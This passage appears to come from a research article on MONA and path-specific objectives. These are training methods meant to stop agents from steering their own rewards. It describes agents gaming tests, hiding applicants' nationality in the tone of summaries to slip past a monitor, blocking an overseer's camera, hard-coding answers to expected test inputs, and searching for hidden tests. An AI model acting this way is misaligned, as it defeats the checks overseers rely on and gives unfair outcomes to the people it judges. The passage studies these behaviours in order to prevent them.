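Ordinary training favours easy tests by 0.5 because it also credits the tests with the program's reward. With MONA the difference is zero, so the agent gains nothing by making the tests easy, though it still learns to write a program that passes.

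Farquhar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.5 Flash in this setting ten times with each method. With ordinary training, the agent wrote correct but very simple tests and earned a high reward, but its programs did badly on separate, thorough tests. With MONA, it earned less reward during training and did better on the thorough tests. Both methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether later reward reached the earlier step, so the comparison shows that credit for a later return can by itself teach an agent to arrange that return in advance. The evidence from released models lacks this kind of controlled comparison.

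The setting was artificial, though, because the researchers had to tell the model that it was a "bad programmer" who should write incorrect solutions. Without that instruction, it had too little to learn. The result shows that the mechanism can operate, but doesn't measure how often it does in ordinary training.

In a second experiment, the agent rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from its summary. By design, nationality always predicted the correct decision, and cash flow predicted it 70 percent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality.

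After ordinary training, the agent scored higher than was possible without using nationality, yet almost never triggered the monitor. It had learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries. It described one Welsh applicant as having a very low ratio of debt to income, and an English applicant with identical finances as having very little disposable income. When the researchers changed only the nationality in an application, the agent's performance dropped sharply, which confirms that its decisions depended on nationality. The same change did not affect the performance of the agent trained with MONA.

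Here the agent's own summary serves as the tool return, because the agent can shape the text before reading it at the next step. The monitor seems to have had little to do with the agent's disguising of nationality. When the researchers once rewarded mentions of nationality by mistake, the agent still hid it, probably because the model already avoided naming nationalities before training.

The third experiment used a small grid world with two boxes and no language model. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 per step, and the task ends once a camera detects a box going in. The agent can get both boxes in if it first uses one to block the camera, which increases its total reward whenever it takes fewer than 100 extra steps. An agent that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera, but a MONA agent didn't.

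MONA fails to prevent this kind of steering if the overseer's estimate depends on outcomes. In a variant of the loan experiment, the researchers computed the estimate by letting a frozen copy of the model finish the task and scoring the copy's decision. The agent again learned to hide nationality in its tone, because that tone affected the frozen copy's decision. Most turn-level credit methods also judge a call by what the tool returned or what happened later, so they don't prevent such steering either.

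MONA also does not prevent reward hacking within a single step. In the programming task, the agent could still write a program that recognises the expected test inputs and prints the stored answers. The overseer's approval is also a reward, and the agent can earn it by persuasion, so MONA solves only part of the fifth case, pressure on a judge.

### What an agent would no longer learn

MONA could have a serious drawback for a search agent. Farquhar and colleagues end a step wherever the environment responds, so each tool call is its own step, and the overseer would have to judge a query before any results came back. This removes the first premise of the steering argument, but also the usual way of learning which queries work. Of the two queries discussed earlier, the first earned 0.78 and the second 0.54. If an overseer rated the first at 0.6 and the second at 0.7, training with MONA would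 make the agent prefer the worse query, however many searches it made.

Long sequences make this worse, because an early call may be useful only in light of what the agent does twenty calls later. An overseer who can't foresee that use has no reason to approve the call. Farquhar and colleagues compare this to a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts first took for a mistake and that MONA would probably never have learned. The size of the loss is hard to estimate because their experiments with language models had two steps each. One discouraging result comes from ToolVerse, where an agent credited at each turn only for meeting that turn's target did no better than before training.

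One compromise is to credit each step with only the next few rewards and rely on the overseer's estimates for the rest. In the grid world, some intermediate horizons let the agent finish the task without blocking the camera, even when those estimates were noisy. For tool use, there may be no horizon that rewards useful queries without also rewarding tampering, since changing a test and running it can take as few steps as making a query and answering from the result.

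In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues recommended more monitoring for current systems rather than MONA, which they developed for future agents whose plans people can't evaluate. Some models have since searched for hidden tests and labels, which makes that advice less reassuring. Even so, nobody seems likely to give up long tool sequences to use MONA while other protections are available.

### Blocking one route to the reward

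Removing credit by route rather than by time would lose less. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, divide the environment into ordinary state and *delicate state*, which is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate. A person's political views are an example. They then score an action by the reward it would have earned if the delicate state had developed as it would after some default action:

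score(a) = reward after a, with the delicate state as it would be after the default action

In the example of the program with the failing test, the test file is the delicate state and the default action is to leave it alone. An honest attempt at a repair still earns 0.3 on average, because it passes the original test 30 percent of the time. Changing the test used to earn 1.0 but now earns 0, because the program is still broken and is scored against the original file. A developer can do this by grading with a clean copy of the tests. Every call that contributed to a real repair keeps its credit, even if it came fifty calls earlier.

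The method protects only what the developer has thought to list. An agent that can't gain from changing a test might change a settings file that the test reads. The method also makes the agent indifferent to the delicate state, so the agent may still delete the test file while tidying up. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt therefore require that such side effects are unlikely to do harm.

Some delicate states can't be copied. To score an agent that has talked a customer out of a complaint, the training code would need to know what the customer would have said otherwise. It could rerun the conversation from an earlier point if the customer were simulated, but it could only guess if the customer were real. The paper notes that experiments alone can't generally determine these scores for effects beyond a single time step, so the developer also needs a model of how the environment works.

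In search, a page that supplies the right year and a page that merely agrees with the agent's guess both affect the answer through the retrieved text. Blocking credit through that text would remove it from good queries as well as from queries that only find agreement. A developer who wants to discourage seeking agreement has to build the distinction into the reward, by checking the answer against something the agent's own searches didn't supply.
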